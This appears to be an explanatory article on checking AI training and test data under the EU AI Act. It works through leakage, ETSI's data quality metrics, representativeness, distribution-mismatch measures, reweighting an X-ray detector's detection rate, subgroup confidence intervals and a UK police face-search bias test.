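These counts do not give a rate for science as a whole. Reviewers probably look where they suspect trouble, and many entries on the list don't say how many papers the reviewers examined. The list also covers research papers rather than products. Even peer review at a leading journal can miss leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

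Kapoor and Narayanan also reproduced studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Four of the studies had leakage, and once they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better. They report that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. An assessor who receives only a provider's written summary couldn't catch such errors either, and needs the code and data, or someone independent who has access to them.

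With that access, an assessor can test for independence in several ways:

- Compare patient codes in the two sets, which should have no patient in common.
- Compare fingerprints to find identical files, then use a similarity measure to find cropped or recompressed copies, and look at the closest pairs by eye.
- Rerun the processing from the raw files, calculating averages and choosing inputs from the training data alone.
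- Black out the lungs in every image and retrain the model. If it still scores well, it is relying on something other than the lungs.

The surest check is to collect new test data after the developers have finished the model.

This is harder with language models because their training text includes much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions and their answers. A developer can search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, but a bug left some overlaps in place, and the company judged retraining too expensive. Even a search without bugs would miss translated or reworded questions. The June 2025 draft of the European dataset standard, which Davenport outlines, deals with the "semantic independence of testing data", a phrase that suggests more than a check for identical text. A customer without access to the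 training text can write new test questions and keep them private.

### Can data quality be scored?

In May 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a technical report, TR 104 180, that tries to put numbers on much of this. ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics, most of them with formulas. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, sorts them into four groups:

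- basic quality, such as whether the data are complete, accurate and free of duplicates
- usability, such as whether they are up to date and someone can trace them to their source
- fairness between groups of people
- privacy

ETSI tried ten of the metrics on data about aircraft engines and eight on US census data. The engine data scored 100% for completeness and accuracy, but the accuracy figure is weak evidence. ETSI took 192 readings from one temperature sensor and counted a reading as an error if it was more than three standard deviations from their average. A sensor that always read ten degrees too high would also have scored 100%. ETSI gives the expected range as 640 to 645 °C in one place and 640 to 645 °R (degrees Rankine) in another, but 642 °R is about 84 °C. In its own traceability check, ETSI had found that the file accompanying the data left the units of some sensors ambiguous,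 and gave a score of three out of four.

The data come from a NASA simulation, as the dataset's name makes clear, but ETSI uses them to represent industrial sensor data and Markovic describes them as sensor readings from aircraft engines. Someone choosing data for a maintenance system would want to know that no physical engine produced them.

The census data date from 1994, and researchers have long used them to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The file marks missing values with a question mark, so a program that looks only for blanks would miss all 4,262. ETSI also found that age, race, sex and country of origin together could single out a person.

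ETSI's measure of "representation bias" gave the most striking result. About 31% of the men in the data (6,662 of 21,790) were high earners, compared with 11% of the women (1,179 of 10,771). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.36. ETSI says people often take a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias.

Even a flawless survey of every US worker in 1994 would have found a gap, because women earned less than men and more of them worked part-time, so the gap is not evidence of a sampling fault. The ratio also doesn't depend on how many women the data include. If someone deleted half of the women's records at random, it would stay at about 0.36. Women make up only a third of the records, although they were nearly half of the US workforce at the time. An assessor should ask how the file's creators selected people, but ETSI's measure would not alert them to this shortfall.

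ETSI acknowledges that nobody can check the recorded incomes from the dataset alone. An assessor would need to compare the gap with an outside source, such as tax records or official earnings statistics for the same year and kinds of workers, to find out whether it reflects real differences in pay. If the outside figures agree, adding more women's records will not close the gap, and whether the gap is a problem depends on the intended use. A historian of wages needs data that show it, but a lender that used the same data to judge applicants would carry the pay differences of 1994 into its decisions.

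The metrics are more useful for finding missing values, duplicates and undocumented fields, which a program can count in every new version of a dataset. But a high score may only mean that the documentation exists. A firm with a documented history for 95 of its 100 most important data items gets 95% on ETSI's lineage metric, but an assessor would still have to trace some of those items to check that their histories are correct. The ETSI document sets no requirements, though ETSI recommends developing the definitions into a formal specification.

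### The draft European dataset standard

prEN 18284, a draft European standard, is meant to guide providers in satisfying Article 10. It covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will define metrics and methods for judging whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The June 2025 draft had separate chapters on raw data and on labels, and others on releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset.

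The standard was still in development in October 2026. Its drafters had reviewed it in January and aimed to send it to the European Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). During the enquiry, national standards bodies vote and anyone interested can comment.

Under an exceptional procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its enquiry skips the formal vote. The committee deals with the comments in the following version, so an error that someone spots during the enquiry could remain in the first edition. The draft may not pass at the first attempt, though. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, failed to win enough votes at its enquiry, which ended in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments.

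Providers preparing for December 2027 have other guidance. The standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 sets out a process for data quality that includes labelling, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*. Japan AISI's *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) is meant to help organisations decide what to check, and who is responsible, when they collect and label data and train a model. Neither document gives a provider the presumption of conformity.

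## When does a dataset represent the intended use?

Images with complete records and correct labels can still come from the wrong mix of patients. Suppose the X-ray company removes the leaked images and tests its software on 200 new X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The software identifies 185 of them, or 92.5%, above the required 90%. But 170 of the 200 come from fixed machines and only 30 from portable ones, so a hospital that relies more on portable machines has reason to doubt that the figure applies there. The company may reply that its test set is representative, but that could mean several things.

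### Six meanings of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what people mean by a representative sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard apply the six meanings they found to AI in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022):

- praise: the writer vouches for the data without giving a reason
- absence of selective forces: nothing in the way people collected the data favoured some cases over others
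- miniature: each kind of case has the same share of the sample as of the population
- typical case: one example stands for a group, as an average patient might
- coverage: every relevant kind of case appears, in whatever proportion
- a placeholder: the writer uses the word loosely and then describes the sampling method

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked for these meanings in 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers used the coverage meaning and 14% used the miniature meaning. At the other, the figures were 84% and 31%. In twelve papers, at least part of the description offered only praise. One paper that introduced a set of questions about dates, for example, sampled long Wikipedia passages and called the result "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

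The miniature and coverage matter most to an assessor because both can be checked against the target population, which is all the people or situations the system will meet in its intended use. Selective forces are a common reason a sample fails as a miniature. If the X-ray company kept only patients who also had a CT scan, to be surer of its labels, its sample would be sicker and harder to diagnose than the patients a hospital normally sees, because doctors send those patients for CT scans.

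According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that a sample should be a miniature of its population. Many statisticians at the time still thought that only a full count would do. Kiær compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population in every respect, because nobody can check every trait and the match would have to cover every combination of traits. A set of X-rays could have the right share of portable machines and the right share of elderly patients but include no elderly patient X-rayed on a portable machine. Anyone who claims that a dataset is a miniature of its population therefore needs to list the traits on which the two were compared.

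### Comparing the two on census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested what difference the choice makes. They used US census survey data on 1,664,500 working people to predict income from nine traits, including age, education and hours worked. Their training data came from California alone. They used different methods to draw samples of about 31,300 people from a pool of about 156,500 Californians.

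They built a miniature by sorting people into 54 groups by age band, sex and race, then drawing at random from each group in proportion to its size. They built a coverage sample by measuring how far each person was from the most similar people in the data and making unusual people more likely to be drawn. They then fitted a linear regression to each sample.

On other Californians, the model trained on the miniature did almost exactly as well as the one trained on the full data. Its average squared error (on the logarithm of income) was 0.7915, compared with 0.7912. The model trained on the coverage sample had an error of 0.8321, about 5% higher. But when the researchers applied the same models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of the 50 places, and its error was on average 4% lower.

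The coverage sample also narrowed the differences between groups. Native Americans make up only 0.9% of the California data, so a miniature of 31,300 people includes about 280 of them. The gap between the model's predictions for White and Native American people, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 with the miniature and 0.16 with the coverage sample. Actual incomes also differ between the groups, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean the predictions are more accurate, but a second measure that accounts for actual income also improved.

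A linear regression fits one simple relationship to everybody, so adding unusual people shifts its predictions for ordinary ones. A more flexible model might lose less accuracy. Sampling for variety also doesn't always help minorities. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite earlier work on image collections in which it failed to improve the representation of women and men, because it could not separate the groups by how the images looked. They also tried another way of sampling for coverage, which lost less accuracy in California (an error of 0.7989) but narrowed the gap between groups much less.

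### Training data and test data have different needs

Training data mainly need to cover the range of cases in the intended use. A model trained without portable X-rays may not learn to read them, and later adjustments can't supply what was missing. Developers can compensate for wrong proportions more easily, for instance by giving rare images more weight, but they have to check the effect. If half of the training images show a collapsed lung but only one emergency patient in 20 has one, the model will tend to overestimate the risk, and the developers will need to adjust the threshold for flagging an image.

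However, given the census result, a miniature may give a lower average error if a system will serve only the population that supplied its training data. The X-ray company sells to hospitals that supplied none of its images. Its situation is closer to using the California model in other states, so coverage is the safer aim.

A test set has to show how well the system will perform in use. An overall detection rate is an average over the test cases, so it is correct for a hospital only if those cases occur in the same proportions as at that hospital. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, say that test data must follow the distribution of cases the model will receive in use, because otherwise the scores don't show how it will perform there.

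A test set that mirrors the patient population must be large to include enough true cases. With one true case in 20 patients, the company would need 4,000 emergency X-rays to obtain 200 true cases. Most developers would rather collect extra true cases, and extra cases of rare kinds, and correct the proportions later. Statisticians have accepted this since the 1930s, when Jerzy Neyman helped to establish sampling by groups. Chasalow and Levy explain that people or images can have unequal chances of being selected, as long as the sampler knows those chances and can use them to weight the results. A good test set therefore has enough cases of every relevant kind and a record of how common each kind is in actual use.

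Some results are misleading without that correction. For example, if software flags 90% of the 200 true cases in a test set and 10% of the 200 other images, it flags 180 true cases and 20 others, so 90% of its flags are right. Among the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, were right. A radiologist who expected the first figure would be surprised by the number of false alarms.

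Developers often create a test set by setting aside part of their data, and use stratified sampling to keep the proportions of, say, men and women the same in both parts. This makes the test set resemble the company's dataset, which may be quite unlike the target population. If 85% of the company's true cases come from fixed machines, a careful split will keep that proportion in the test set, even if the proportion in the target population is different.

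Stratifying also becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Two machine types, two patient positions, two sexes, four age bands and five hospitals make 160 combinations, so 200 true cases would average little more than one per combination. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers often only match each trait separately, which can hide poor performance for a combination such as Black women. They regard the choice of traits as a value judgement because it determines which groups' results the test will measure well.

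### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's data rules as they stand after the July 2026 amendment. Paragraph 3 requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. A recital to the Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), applies the same standards to labels.

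For the X-ray software, paragraph 4 clearly covers the use of portable machines in emergency departments. It could also cover which diseases are common locally. In a region with a lot of tuberculosis, many patients have scarred lungs, which might cause false alarms that never occurred in the test.

The Act does not specify whether "representative" means a miniature or coverage, which traits count, or how close a match is sufficient. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses a draft with the same wording and notes that "sufficiency" has no legal definition, so providers would judge their own datasets until standards or guidelines gave more detail. The draft dataset standard is still unfinished, and the Commission's guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026)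 reports that guidance on complying with the requirements is to follow.

The last sentence of paragraph 3 lets a provider meet these criteria with a combination of datasets. This is sensible for training, because images from one hospital can fill the gaps in another's. Read literally, though, the sentence might also let a company argue that portable X-rays in its training set make up for their absence from its test set. An assessor shouldn't accept that argument, because a test without portable X-rays doesn't measure how well the system performs on them.

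Outsiders may be unable to check whether a dataset represents the intended use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that an auditor would need access to all the training data or a large enough random sample to judge whether the data are representative, and that existing rules often don't provide that much access.

### Three measures of mismatch

An assessor who knows the proportions in the target population can use standard measures of how far a dataset departs from them. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, compares three. All three start by dividing the cases into bins, which are either categories or intervals within a range of values. For each bin *i*, let pᵢ be its share of the target population and qᵢ its share of the dataset,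 and let *n* be the number of cases in the dataset.

The *chi-squared test* compares the count in each bin with the count that the target would lead one to expect:

χ² = Σ (n·qᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

If the total is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the dataset fails. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares the shares instead of the counts:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

*Cramér's V*, in the form that Stefani and colleagues print, takes the chi-squared total and removes the effect of the number of cases:

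V = √(χ² / n)

D and V are both zero when the dataset matches the target exactly, and they grow with the mismatch.

Suppose that 40% of true cases at the hospital come from portable machines. In the company's test set of 200, the share is 15%, so there are 30 portable cases instead of the expected 80, and 170 fixed cases instead of the expected 120. The chi-squared statistic is 2,500/80 + 2,500/120, or 52.1. With two bins, anything above 3.84 fails at the usual 5% level, so the test set fails. The divergence is 0.18 and Cramér's V is 0.51.

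To interpret such numbers, Stefani and colleagues propose these ratings:

| Rating | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

By this table, the X-ray test set is "moderate" on one measure and a "fail" on the other, although both describe the same 30 and 170 images. The researchers adapted the thresholds from different statistical conventions, so a "moderate" in one column may not correspond to a "moderate" in the other. They say that the thresholds are guidance values and that the regulator sets none.

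A different weakness of the chi-squared test is that its result depends on the size of the dataset. If 41% of the cases are portable instead of 40%, a dataset of 1,000 cases has a chi-squared total of 0.4 and passes, while a dataset of 100,000 cases has a total of 41.7 and fails. The test checks whether a difference could be due to chance, and in a large enough dataset even a trivial difference could not. A small dataset can pass despite a large difference, which gives a company that has to pass the test a reason to collect less data. With only 20 true cases, five of them portable, the total is 1.9 and the dataset passes, although 25% is far from 40%.

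### The collision-avoidance study

Stefani and colleagues applied the measures to two experimental neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of such systems to show that their data are complete and representative of the system's operational design domain, its listed operating conditions. EASA does not say how closely the data must match those conditions.

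The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier flight simulations, which their colleagues and they had run for other purposes. They divided the range of most inputs into 100 bins and compared the data with a target distribution for each input. These are the results for six of the eight inputs:

| Input | Target distribution | Bins filled | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
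| Relative altitude of the two aircraft | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own rate of climb or descent | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach (climb network) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
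| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The time to closest approach confirmed the problem with the chi-squared test. The simulator recorded each encounter at a steady rate, so the times were spread almost perfectly evenly, as the target required. The test still rejected them for every number of bins the researchers tried, and the researchers dropped it as a criterion.

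The relative altitude data cover the domain well but are far from a miniature of the target distribution. The domain extends from 2,800 feet below the other aircraft to 2,800 feet above it, and the data reach nearly every part of that range. But most of the simulated encounters lie within 500 feet, while the target distribution has a much larger share at greater separations. It is less obvious why these proportions count as a failure on one measure and as good on the other.

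The two measures are sensitive to different faults. Suppose a bin should hold 1% of the data. If it were empty, the divergence would be infinite, so the researchers replace the zero with one in a million, and the bin adds 0.09 to the divergence. It adds only 0.01 to χ²/n, the quantity under the square root in Cramér's V. If the bin holds 10% of the data instead, it adds 0.81 to χ²/n and slightly lowers the divergence. An assessor worried about gaps should therefore look at the divergence, and one who suspects that a few conditions dominate the data should look at Cramér's V. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two measures on altitude to the empty bins.

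That explanation is probably incomplete, because the published values of Cramér's V seem to be about ten times smaller than the printed formula gives. When a mismatch is small, χ²/n is close to twice the divergence. For the distance to the other aircraft, the unrounded divergence of 0.0236 implies a V of about 0.22, but the study's table lists 0.0212. The V for the turning network's time to closest approach is too small by the same factor. Dividing by the square root of 99, one less than the number of bins, would explain the difference, and the researchers describe a version of V in their discussion that also corrects for the number of bins.

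Under the printed formula, relative altitude would have a V of about 1.67, far into the "fail" range, and the two measures would agree. The thresholds come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's scale for the undivided version, so they are too lenient for values ten times smaller. The percentage of 100 bins that are filled should also be a whole number, which 89.65% is not, so that column was presumably calculated by dividing the range differently. An assessor who received this table from a provider would also need the code.

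Even if the calculation were correct, either the data or the target could be at fault. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking the target from real operations where possible, otherwise from simulations, then from a physical argument, and lastly from expert judgement. For this demonstration they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small differences in altitude and that their broad normal curve partly explains the failure. The simulated data may therefore be closer to real encounters than the target is, and the same 1.97 million rows could have passed against a narrower curve.

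Their proposed rule avoids some of these difficulties by checking coverage first. Every bin must contain at least one case before anyone compares the proportions, and both measures must then be within the agreed limits. Relative altitude fails this coverage check. The researchers say that one case per bin is a weak requirement. The rule also checks each input separately, so the data could pass while lacking some dangerous combination of inputs. Such combinations need separate tests.

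### Correcting the X-ray result

None of these measures shows how much a mismatch matters. If the company's images all came from weekdays, the mismatch with a hospital's full week of images would be large, but the software might perform just as well on weekend images. The share of portable machines matters because the software is worse at reading their images. It found 161 of the 170 true cases from fixed machines (94.7%) and 24 of the 30 from portable ones (80%).

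An assessor can use those two rates to estimate performance at the hospital, by multiplying each by the share of true cases that the hospital gets from that kind of machine:

expected rate = Σ (share of the group in use × detection rate for the group in the test)

With 60% of true cases from fixed machines and 40% from portable ones, the overall rate is 0.60 × 0.947 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 88.8%. The software passed its company's test with 92.5% but falls short of the required 90% at this hospital, even though neither the software nor the images have changed.

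This is called reweighting because each test case counts more or less than once. A group's weight is its share in use divided by its share in the test set, so each portable case counts 2.67 times and each fixed case 0.71 times. By the same calculation, the expected rate stays at 90% or above as long as no more than 32% of true cases come from portable machines, so hospitals within that limit can rely on the software. The company could put the limit in its statement of intended use.

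The 40% has to be the share of portable X-rays among patients who have a collapsed lung. A hospital can easily count the share among all its X-rays, but patients too ill to go to the X-ray room may be more likely to have a collapsed lung, which would make the share among patients with the condition higher. The false-alarm rate needs a separate correction that uses the shares among patients without a collapsed lung.

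Reweighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few images, because the 30 portable cases now account for 40% of the score. If the software had found one more of them, the estimate would have been 90.2%, a pass. Any verdict therefore needs a confidence interval that reflects how small the group is. Testing more portable X-rays is the better remedy.

### Traits nobody recorded

The formula assumes that, within each group, the cases in the test resemble the cases in use. Suppose that, in the test, the software found 18 of the 20 portable cases in which the patient was sitting up and six of the ten in which the patient was lying flat. If patients are lying flat in two-thirds of the hospital's portable cases, the detection rate for portable machines there would be 70% instead of 80%, and the overall rate would be 84.8% instead of 88.8%. An assessor could make this correction if the company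 had recorded the patients' positions. Otherwise, the assessor would see no problem with the 88.8% figure, even though it would be four points too high.

A trait such as ethnicity may be missing from a hospital's patient data because nobody thought to record it or because it is sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help where companies have the data but hesitated to use them.

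The only general protection is to draw cases at random from the target population, because a random sample tends to match it on unrecorded traits as well as recorded ones. Chasalow and Levy quote Margaret Hogg, an early advocate of random sampling, who argued that nothing else lets a statistician reason from the traits someone has checked to those nobody can check. In a small example from the census experiment, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard built their miniature by age, sex and race, and it also closely matched California on weekly hours of work, which they had not used.

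A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, and a sample from one hospital represents only that hospital, with the machines and patients it has at the time. That is enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest first running a risky system in "shadow mode", where it processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. A hospital that takes 50 emergency chest X-rays a day, with one true case in 20, would have 200 true cases after 80 days, with its own mix of X-rays taken on portable machines and of patients lying flat.

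## How is performance compared across subgroups?

The X-ray software found 24 of the 30 collapsed lungs (80%) on images from portable machines. Patients X-rayed on portable machines are a *subgroup*, a part of the target population for which an assessor reports performance separately. The company might attribute the six misses to chance, and with so few images it could be right. Small numbers are a common problem when comparing subgroups.

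### Choosing the groups

Some of the groups to compare come from equality law, which in the EU and the UK forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnicity, age, disability and religion. Others depend on how the system works, and for the X-ray software these include the type of machine, the patient's position, the size of the collapse and the hospital. Religion has no plausible effect on an X-ray, so an assessor can leave it out here, but it might matter for software that reads job applications.

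Combinations of traits can matter more than any single trait. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photo of their face. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Separate averages for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

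Broad labels can also hide differences. In its face recognition tests, NIST reports results for South Asia and East Asia separately. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a single group for Asia would combine people who look too different from each other.

The trait that defines a group may not cause its results. If the software misses more collapsed lungs in patients over 80, this may be because staff X-ray more of them lying flat. An assessor can check this by comparing older and younger patients X-rayed in the same position.

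### Which errors to compare

For each group, an assessor can compare:

- the detection rate, the share of true cases that the system flags
- the false-alarm rate, the share of other cases that it flags
- the share of flags that are right
- calibration, which means that of the patients to whom the system gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the condition

These measures usually can't all be equal across groups if the condition is more common in one group than another. Suppose that the software had the same detection rate (90%) and false-alarm rate (10%) on both kinds of machine, but that a collapsed lung was four times as common among patients X-rayed on portable machines:

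| Per 1,000 patients | Fixed machines | Portable machines |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 45 | 180 |
| False alarms | 95 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 69% |
| Share of unflagged patients who have a collapsed lung | 0.6% | 2.7% |

If *b* is the base rate (the share of the group with the condition), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

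share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When *d* and *f* are fixed, this share rises with *b*. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the three measures can't all match across groups with different base rates unless the system raises no false alarms or detects nothing. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a similar result for calibration in 2016.

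The same conflict had arisen earlier over COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as White people to have been rated a higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both findings could be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. Those rates can be misleading because they depend on whom the police arrest, much as the health algorithm's cost label depended on who received care.

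An assessor therefore has to choose the measure that matters most for the intended use. The hospital that only reorders its reading list should look first at the detection rate, because patients the software misses wait longer. The hospital that wants to send unflagged patients home should look at the last row of the table. Even with equal error rates, its patients imaged on portable machines would be more than four times as likely to go home with a collapsed lung.

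### What 30 cases can show

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The simplest formula works badly for small groups. If the software had found all 30 cases, for instance, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as though 30 images had proved perfection. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, it is:

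(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 out of 30, the interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. The required 90% is just inside it, so the test can neither confirm that the software meets the requirement on portable machines nor rule it out. Even a perfect score would not have been enough, because the interval for 30 out of 30 starts at 88.6%. For fixed machines, where the software found 161 of 170 cases, the interval runs from 90.2% to 97.2%, a narrow pass.

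To find out how many cases a test needs, an assessor chooses an expected rate *p* and an acceptable margin of error *m*:

n = z²·p(1 − p) / m²

For a margin of five percentage points around 90%, this gives 138.3, which rounds up to 139 true cases. The hospital described earlier would see one true case a day from its portable machines, so it would need 139 days to collect them. Halving the margin would require four times as many cases.

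A test with 139 cases could still be inconclusive. The whole interval would lie above 90% only if the software found at least 133 of them, and below 90% only if it found 118 or fewer. For any result in between, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The company promised 90%, so the hospital can reasonably treat the software as unproven on portable machines until the company shows otherwise.

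These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Ten images of one patient provide much less information than one image from each of ten patients, so an assessor should count patients rather than images.

### Many comparisons and small groups

The 30 portable cases are good evidence that the software's miss rate differs between the two kinds of machine. The software missed 15 cases overall. If the kind of machine made no difference, six or more of those 15 would be portable cases only about 1.3% of the time.

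The difference between machines would be less convincing if the company had compared 20 pairs of groups and reported only this one. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold is 64%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold would then be 0.25%, and the difference between machines would no longer be statistically significant.

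The correction also makes real differences easier to miss, so a provider could hide an awkward result by adding unnecessary comparisons. An assessor can prevent this by naming a few important comparisons before the test, explaining why they were chosen, and using any others only to suggest what to test next.

If a group is too small, the best remedy is to collect more cases, perhaps from several hospitals. Merging it with another group makes sense only if there is reason to expect similar performance. A statistical model can use data from larger groups, but it pulls the small group's estimate towards theirs and may hide the difference the assessor is looking for. In a test of iris recognition, NIST left out results for groups with too few people. Publishing the count and the interval is more useful than omitting the result, unless doing so risks identifying someone, because readers can then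 see that nobody has established how well the system works for that group. The provider can also exclude the group from the intended use until it has the evidence.

### The police face-search test

British police use Cognitec's face-search software on the Police National Database, which forces use to share intelligence. An officer submits a photo of an unknown suspect, and the software compares it with custody photos and returns a list of possible matches for officers to review. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software.

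The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photos. The database had about 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White), chosen because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

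When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photo first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A buyer who saw only this figure would think the software almost perfect for everyone. But a search for someone who is not in the database can produce only wrong candidates. To limit these, police can set a threshold, a minimum similarity score that a photo must reach to appear on the list. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for absent people that still return a candidate:

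| Threshold | Right person found | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

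The last six columns give the false-positive rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 3.8% for women and 9.9% for Black women. Separate rates by race and sex would not show this last figure. A false positive puts at risk the person whose custody photo wrongly appears on the list, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photo.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a racial gap in false negatives. The software then found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the White people and 86.9% of the Black people.

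The difference for Black women is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Their false positive rate has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 15%. The rate for White people was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 points, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for all their false positives. The ratio between the two groups' rates could therefore change greatly in another test.

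The laboratory reported 12 main comparisons and considered a correction for multiple testing unnecessary. With a Bonferroni correction, the differences by ethnicity and between Black women and Black men would still be statistically significant, but the overall difference in false positives between women and men would not.

The choice of fairness measure also affects the conclusion. One of NIST's summary measures divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For the six groups in the table, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 improves this ratio from 4.5 to 2.6, but it also widens the gap between Black women and White men from 37 percentage points to 63 and increases false positives in every group. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single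 metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems.

Unlike the test, police don't search for equal numbers of people from each group. The laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70 if each group's share of searches matched its share of arrests, which is about 1% for Black women and 69% for White men. Black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates and White men 29%. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database. With many algorithms, more photos mean more chances of a false match, so false match rates at a given threshold could be much higher.

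### What police did with the result

Wilding and Boffey write in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the problem for a year before the laboratory completed this report. The laboratory had warned them in an earlier review in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the month after making it.

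That fall could mean that police lost many good leads, or that many of the earlier leads were wrong. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven in every 100 correct matches, but real search photos are often worse than the volunteers' photos. To find out, police would need to count how many of the lost leads had identified the right person.

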